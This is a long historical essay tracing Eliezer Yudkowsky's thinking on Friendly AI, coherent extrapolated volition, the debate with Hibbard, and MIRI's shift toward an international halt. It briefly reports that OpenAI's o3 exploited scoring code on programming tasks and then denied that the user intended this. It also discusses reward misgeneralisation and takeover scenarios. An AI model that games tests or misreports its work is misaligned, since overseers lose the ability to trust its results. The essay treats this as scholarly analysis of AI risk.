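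Yudkowsky largely conceded that the programmers still choose the starting point. Different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, and "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." To keep that influence fair, he asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda if its programmers were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would tell them to extrapolate from everyone rather than write their present beliefs into it, and he then had to follow the same advice. The test rules out openly favouring oneself, but it doesn't determine how far to extrapolate or whose minds to include. He began with living humans and let them decide later whether chimpanzees should count.

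Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) called CEV clearer than the Institute's earlier guidelines but still politically naive. Hibbard noted that Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense had far more money than the Institute. If the Institute did build a superintelligence first, he expected the government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whom the government had threatened with prison over an encryption device he tried to patent in 1977. Hibbard also asked what would happen if CEV found no agreement and shut itself down, since nothing would then stop someone else from building a superintelligence by another method. Yudkowsky's safe failure is safe only in that it leaves the world no worse off than before, and by his own account the world was already in great danger.

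Hibbard also asked what values would guide the AI while it was still learning enough to extrapolate anyone's volition. In the essay, Yudkowsky says only that programmers would teach the AI and that it should stop and call them when unsure. Two of Hibbard's other points are weaker. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming a final state for humanity, although Yudkowsky meant the initial dynamic to be replaced. He also argued, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Roger Penrose's extension of it, that an AI whose goal could be proved stable would probably be less capable than humans. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent mathematical system of a certain strength leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose's further claim that human reasoning escapes this limit is widely disputed, because nobody has shown that it does.

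Nick Bostrom gave CEV a long and fairly sympathetic assessment in *Superintelligence* (2014). He noted that the proposal leaves important questions open, such as whose volitions count and how much agreement is enough. He compared it with telling a superintelligence to do whatever is morally right, which would avoid those questions but might be very bad for people if morality demanded their sacrifice. Yudkowsky had accepted that risk in 1998. With CEV, he wanted the AI to care about people's wish to survive simply because they had it.

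### The 2008 chapter: other minds need not resemble ours

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the dangers of AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The argument is about two years older than the book. Yudkowsky circulated a draft in June 2006, and the fuller draft, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated 31 August of that year.

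Yudkowsky began with the danger that "people conclude too early that they understand it." People predict others by imagining themselves in their place, which works because all humans share the same basic mental machinery. Complex machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone has its parts. If an adaptation needs ten genes and each is present in only half the population, just one person in 1,024 will have the complete set. An AI does not share this evolutionary history, and Yudkowsky wrote that any two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia.

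People imagine nonhuman minds as human even when they explicitly believe otherwise. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, people who said that God could be in many places at once retold stories as if God were in one place, doing one thing at a time. A separate group made the same mistake, to a lesser degree, about Uncomp, a fictional supercomputer whose sensors covered the Earth.

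Yudkowsky described AI as an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the world toward a narrow set of outcomes, rather than as a human-like mind. For example, when a friend drives you to the airport through a strange city, you can predict that you will get there without knowing which turns your friend will take. Natural selection is also an optimization process, though it has no mind. An AI could steer toward almost any outcome, so you can predict little about what it will do just from knowing that it is powerful.

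Yudkowsky used the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will contain one. He applied the same criticism to predictions that AI will cure diseases and to predictions that it will exterminate humanity. He concluded that someone has to choose a particular AI that they have reason to expect will have good effects. This argument is a strong reply to his earlier view that intelligence would bring morality with it, but it doesn't establish how likely a bad outcome is. Possible minds may be mostly alien, but developers don't pick one at random, so the danger depends on how well their methods select among them.

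He used the same reasoning to reject the claim that Friendly AI is impossible because an AI could rewrite its own goals. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he didn't want people to die, and an AI with good goals would have a similar reason to keep them. The AI might still damage its goals by accident. He suggested that it prove each change correct, as engineers do for chips with 155 million transistors, though he offered no such proof for an AI.

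### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky divided failures into two overlapping kinds. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing, so even success would not help anyone. In a technical failure, the system does not work as its builders think it does. His main example of technical failure came from Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 to train simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, rewarding them when people were happy.

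Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence trained on smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He compared this to a story about the US Army, which *Machine learning and unintended consequences* reprints from the chapter. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network sorted them perfectly, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days. The story has circulated in many versions and may never have happened, though the kind of error it describes is real.

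Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it reward, is a general framework and not the simple type of network in the tank story. He also found the scenario contradictory, since it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. By 2004 he had already changed his proposal so that the AI would keep learning what happiness was, with people's agreement as the reward, and on 7 June 2006 he wrote that he repudiated the hard-wired version.

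Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that the AI would see the difference but might still put the smiley in the category it had learned to call good. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked good, and a collection of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked bad. "Human smiles are good" fits every example, and so does "smile shapes are good". The two rules give different answers only when the AI meets a smiley face, and it cannot tell from the picture which rule the programmers meant. More computing power does not help, because both rules fit the data equally well. Correction would also come too late. As Yudkowsky had pointed out six days earlier, a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so the programmers never mark it down for them, and by the time it can make them it is too powerful to correct. He thought the 2004 version had the same flaw, because an AI rewarded for agreement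 might build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

On 15 June Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what counts as human, and that an intelligent enough machine rewarded for matching their judgments would learn to match them. He was right that an AI can learn human categories, and his best point was that Yudkowsky had focused on a crude version of the idea. But an AI may understand what people mean and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Hibbard's answer works only if the reward still matches people's real judgments once the AI can interfere with it.

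Recent systems provide some support for each man's view. Language models easily distinguish a happy person from a drawing of a smile, and can usually explain what a user intends. In June 2025, however, the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring code, and had answered "no" when asked afterwards whether the user intended this. This is evidence that a system can understand an instruction without following it, but not that training normally produces goals as strange as molecular smileys, or that a more capable system would take over the world to satisfy them.

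By the time of this exchange, Yudkowsky had also rejected his own design. He told Hibbard that "Creating Friendly AI" was "a legitimate example of what not to do", and that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he still thought correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other approaches.

### Sudden jumps and the nuclear pile

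Yudkowsky thought the builders of an AI with the wrong goals might not have years to notice the problem, which would make it more dangerous. On a scale of intelligence from amoeba to human, the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point, although people picture them as opposite ends. An AI could spend a long time below that point and then pass it quickly. It might also suddenly gain far more hardware or become able to improve itself.

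He illustrated self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago football stadium in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. The pile reached a k of 1.0006, a figure also found in the US government's history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Generations were about a tenth of a second apart, so there were about 1,200 in two minutes. Since 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2, the reaction doubled every two minutes.

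The reaction grew that slowly only because a small fraction of neutrons emerge seconds late, which raises the average emission time. If the pile had reached the same k on prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled about every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand and had calculated which layer of the pile would make it critical.

For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each self-improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of about 1,700 before the process stops, but if k is 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely. A tiny change in an AI could have an enormous effect, and no one could predict the speed of the resulting AI from years of slow research. This arithmetic holds only if k stays constant. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, k falls and the process may stall, as Yudkowsky had acknowledged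 in 1998. The analogy shows that a sudden jump is possible, but it doesn't provide an estimate of k for any real AI.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for the book Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025, adds that Fermi ran his pile at low power, which avoided many of the complications of commercial reactors. At higher power, an unknown effect could have pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone had time to respond.

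### Who has to cooperate

In the chapter, Yudkowsky sorted responses to the danger by how many people have to cooperate. He dismissed plans that need everyone, such as a worldwide agreement never to build AI, because a single group could defeat them. Plans that need a majority, such as legislation, can work, but their supporters may need decades to build a movement and win. He preferred local plans, in which a small group with enough talent and money completes a specific task, such as building the first Friendly AI, whatever the rest of the world does.

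That preference depends on the sudden jump. If the first superintelligence quickly gains a decisive lead, one careful project can settle the outcome for everyone. But if many AIs improve gradually, making one of them Friendly doesn't change the others, and the public movement and government oversight that Hibbard wanted become much more necessary. Yudkowsky had good arguments that a jump could happen, but he based his strategy on the assumption that it would. He still wanted to build the AI, which he thought might be humanity's "best hope of survival" against the other dangers it faced.

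## The 2008 essays: what Yudkowsky said he had got wrong

In September and October 2008 Yudkowsky published twelve essays on the blog Overcoming Bias about how his thinking had changed up to about 2003. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) collects them as an illustration of how irrational beliefs work, with Yudkowsky himself as the example. In the essays he gives his younger selves names such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001" and criticises them as if they were other people.

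### The 1997 argument

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructs his 1997 attempt to prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He began by admitting that he didn't know whether life had any meaning. If it had none, every outcome was worth the same, so building a superintelligence could not be a mistake. If it had meaning, people had failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy and needed a more intelligent mind to find it for them.

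| | If life has meaning | If life has no meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Build a superintelligence | It finds out what is right and does it | Worth 0 |
| Don't build one | People probably never find out what is right | Worth 0 |

Let p be the probability that life has meaning. Building is worth B and not building is worth N if life has meaning, and both are worth zero if it doesn't. Their expected values are therefore pB and pN, so if B is greater than N, building is better for any p above zero. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning against anyone who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right and the critic had no grounds for objecting.

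The arithmetic is correct, but the table leaves out the possibility that there is no purpose every possible mind must accept, and that people still care a great deal about staying alive. Suppose this case has probability q, and that building a superintelligence in it does harm L, which could be the death of everyone on Earth. The term qL doesn't cancel, so building is now better only if p(B − N) is greater than qL.

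The top left entry is also wrong. A superintelligence could learn exactly what people value without pursuing it, just as an atheist can learn what a religion forbids without obeying it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had thought of "should" as something that would compel any mind that worked it out. He had assumed, without noticing, that this was what people meant by "right". He had also thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, which is why a meaningless life scored zero. Only differences between outcomes affect a choice, so the column would cancel just as well if every entry were 100.

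He answered the objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic by saying that, by the same reasoning, nothing could exist, since every real thing has to come from another real thing. He grouped morality with existence and consciousness as three linked "hard problems" and suspected that the solution lay in unknown physics, perhaps quantum mechanics with tiny loops in time. He thought all this was too hard for humans, so he left it to the superintelligence. The AI would therefore settle the question on which everyone's safety depended after humans could no longer stop it.

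Yudkowsky was good at refuting other people, and in 2008 he thought he would have found the gap if he had been as hard on his own ideas. He had also talked himself out of defining "intelligence" and "morality" rigorously, because he thought earlier definitions had missed the point.

### From a small doubt to a full stop

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls realizing in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. On his premises, there would be nothing right about respecting that preference in a meaningless world. But those people would still have a reason to oppose his project, and a fight over it might ruin things if life did have meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky did not want someone to help him out of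 altruism and then regret it.

So he began to ask what morality he could give an AI as a fallback, in case superintelligences didn't get their motives from logic. This forced him to think about morality in terms a programmer could use. He came to believe that his reasons for starting had hardly mattered, and that his thinking improved because he was finally working on the details.

At this stage, Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's contingency plan for a case he considered unlikely. That made it easier for him to change his mind, since he could admit a 10 per cent chance of having been wrong, then 20 per cent, without feeling that the world was lost. It also let him keep most of his strategy. He gave up the open-source project, but he still meant to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money, and he kept repeating his arguments against relinquishment. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008),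 he describes his 2001 self as finding new justifications for the same plan.

Yudkowsky dates the real break to late 2002. He had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his AI design stuck too closely to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for people to build. His view changed when he tried to write a science fiction story in which a physical effect, with no mind or evolution behind it, forced a particular outcome to happen. If C had to happen, then B had to happen first to cause it, and A before that. Natural selection, human intelligence and this fictional effect all steered the future into a narrow range, and from these three examples he arrived at the general idea of an optimization process.

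The word "goal" had made Yudkowsky picture someone who wants things and might reconsider them. A process that merely steers contains a model linking actions to outcomes and a function that scores the outcomes. It would steer somewhere else if given a different function, but it wouldn't reconsider the one it has. When he looked at his 1997 design this way, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He doesn't explain why, but presumably an AI told to serve a purpose it has yet to discover would keep gathering whatever is useful for any purpose, and would never stop if there was nothing to discover.

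Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, says that he avoided telling himself he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused the excuse that he had never written the code, since he had fully intended to. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk of a basic mistake, but had never felt that the mistake could happen. He came to see that a project could follow the rules of science, mean well, be the best available, and still kill everyone. He decided to say that he wasn't ready to write code, although he knew this would lose him respect among people who wanted to build AI.

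Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, objected in the comments. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky would probably come second and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness is not a module to add to an AI, and that nobody can see what the problem requires while watching rivals. This was a good reason not to launch a dangerous AI himself, but it does not answer Legg's objection, because a careful project that stops does nothing to stop the others.

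Yudkowsky took his new standard from probability theory. His essay *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) begins with a puzzle. A mathematician says that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. What is the chance that both are boys? The usual answer is 1/3, because boy–boy is one of three equally likely combinations that include a boy. But that is right only if a mother of one boy and one girl would always mention the boy. If she is equally likely to say "at least one is a girl", the chance is ¼ ÷ (¼ + ½ × ½) = ½.

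Yudkowsky saw E. T. Jaynes expose such assumptions systematically in the textbook *Probability Theory*. Jaynes would reach the same result by several legitimate methods, then find the bad step in other people's answers. Yudkowsky resolved to accept an AI design only if he understood the problem well enough to see that it could not be done any other way. None of his old theories came close to meeting that standard, so he "called a full stop" and turned to probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to minds that modify themselves.

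### Checking his memory against the documents

Yudkowsky warned readers not to rely on his chronology. He could hardly bear to reread his old writing, and people who had been there had already corrected him once. He was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year".

Yudkowsky's earlier writing supports the main outline of his 2008 account. In "Creating Friendly AI" he had already described a year or two of acting entirely on the possibility of an objective morality. In the 2004 essay on CEV he admitted to a "huge philosophical blunder" made at sixteen and not faced until he was twenty. He turned twenty-one in September 2000, the month he set aside his AI design to write about benevolence, and Atkins had co-founded the Institute that July. If he is right that he was thinking of Atkins, the first doubt probably came around that summer. He had therefore publicly disowned the blunder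 at least four years before the 2008 essays, which mainly add the reasoning behind it and the story of the later break.

Yudkowsky recalled in 2008 that his younger self had seen no hint of danger in superintelligence, but his September 1998 post about people being taken apart for their atoms shows that he had seen the danger and accepted it.

His memory of Friendly AI as only a contingency plan is also hard to reconcile with the worst-case assumptions of the 2001 design. The design alone doesn't show whether he was more worried in 2001 than he remembered or whether, as he explained it, he acknowledged the danger without believing in it emotionally, like a teenager who knows about car accidents but still doesn't wear a seat belt.

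The documents don't confirm the break of late 2002 either. One reader found a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, if someone would provide at least $100 million a year. The reader couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wrote it before or after his realisation. In his exchanges with Hibbard, Yudkowsky called "Creating Friendly AI" incomplete in 2003 and didn't reject it until 2006. He may have privately abandoned his old theories all at once, but he took longer to reject them publicly.

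### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance who put the risk this century in the low to middle single digits, thought that too many people were taking his word for it. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, listed predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident:

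- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 the Institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with modest computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, which he pictured as "a brain in a box in a basement".

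Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as more conclusive than they were. He called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He complained that in the autobiographical essays Yudkowsky explains why he took so long to worry about AI but doesn't admit that his forecasts failed. That is a fair reading. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky says that the threat of nanoweapons was no excuse for rushing, but he doesn't say that he had been wrong about when they would arrive.

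Yudkowsky did return to the subject in a 2021 dialogue, where he makes fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted AI in 2020 and nanowar before 2015. Some of Garfinkel's critics cited this as an admission. They added that Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time, that he had labelled the 2001 date a guess, and that his website tells readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person. They argued that someone who visibly learns from his mistakes deserves more trust, and that it would be perverse to penalise Yudkowsky for publishing his early opinions when other people's youthful errors are lost.

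Another AI researcher defended Yudkowsky by arguing that original thinkers make more big claims than cautious ones, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He advised readers to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that being innovative and giving accurate probabilities are separate abilities, and that people choosing what to work on need to know whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99 per cent. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly defended his claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, but he still thought the pattern he had seen was real.

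I think the essays are good evidence that Yudkowsky can give up a belief on which he had staked his career.

The 2008 essays are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's forecasting, because the mistake he analyses in them was about what a superintelligence would want, while most of Garfinkel's examples are about how soon and how suddenly a technology would arrive.

### Whether the Institute still meant to build it

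Yudkowsky called a full stop to coding but did not give up on building a superintelligence. Wei Dai, who had argued against the Institute's plan since 2004, returned to the argument on LessWrong in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai wrote that around 2013 MIRI still planned to build a world-altering Friendly AI, and that this would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Dai argued that a small team could not have been sure of finding every hidden flaw, so it would have had to either launch recklessly or never launch. It would have relied on its own disputed theory of ethics and gained enormous power without the public's consent. Dai also blamed the plan for inspiring DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

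Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this history. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, and he remembered them trying to make progress on alignment, build a research field and improve the judgment of important decision-makers. He saw a large difference between planning to take over the world and advising whoever builds a very powerful AI on how to use it. Dai removed a phrase about taking over the world from his post. Habryka reread the old discussions and accepted that people had seriously argued for going ahead and building the AI.

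The evidence supports Dai for the 2000s, since Yudkowsky openly preferred in the 2008 chapter that a small group build the first Friendly AI. By 2013 Yudkowsky's position was less strict. In a conversation about MIRI's strategy that October, recorded by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2013), he said that the work didn't necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement". But he wanted a project with far more concern for safety than any he saw at the time, which left few candidates besides MIRI.

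Another commenter distinguished building AI from talking about it. Legg first heard about general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. If Yudkowsky sped up the race, he may have done so more through such contacts than through any AI MIRI tried to build.

### Coming round to a halt

Yudkowsky's distrust of regulation lasted much longer than his faith in superintelligence. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces it to his childhood. His father used to say that today's regulators would have banned the car to protect the saddle industry, and at nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technology against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. In 2008 he still thought this upbringing had been mostly right about the harm caution can do. He cited an estimate that slow drug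 approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. One reader objected that the estimate leaves out the useless or harmful products that nobody tries to sell because regulators exist. The comparison also works only for mistakes that people survive and can learn from, and Yudkowsky had already concluded that AI was different.

Yudkowsky continued to doubt that a ban could work. In a 2016 interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky wanted a secret research project on an island, with pay matching that of the top hedge funds, so that people could study AI without their publications bringing disaster closer. He did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would "delay AI timelines for very long"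 when computers were everywhere.

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. He and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, with the computing power needed for advanced AI concentrated where inspectors can monitor it. He had rejected this kind of plan in 2001 and again in the 2008 chapter because it needs nearly universal cooperation. Dai attributes MIRI's change of direction mainly to evidence that alignment was harder than it had hoped. The growing scale of AI also weakens the objection Yudkowsky gave Horgan, since governments can find a warehouse of specialised chips more easily than a program on an ordinary computer.

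A halt would answer Legg's 2008 objection, because it would apply to the careless projects as well as the careful one. Yudkowsky may still have had some doubts about how long it could last. One participant in the 2025 discussion understood him to believe that a halt could give people perhaps ten or twenty years, after which they would need another plan. Habryka suggested that MIRI might want to follow a ban with a programme to enhance human intelligence. In 2002, Yudkowsky had wanted $100 million a year for research on this.
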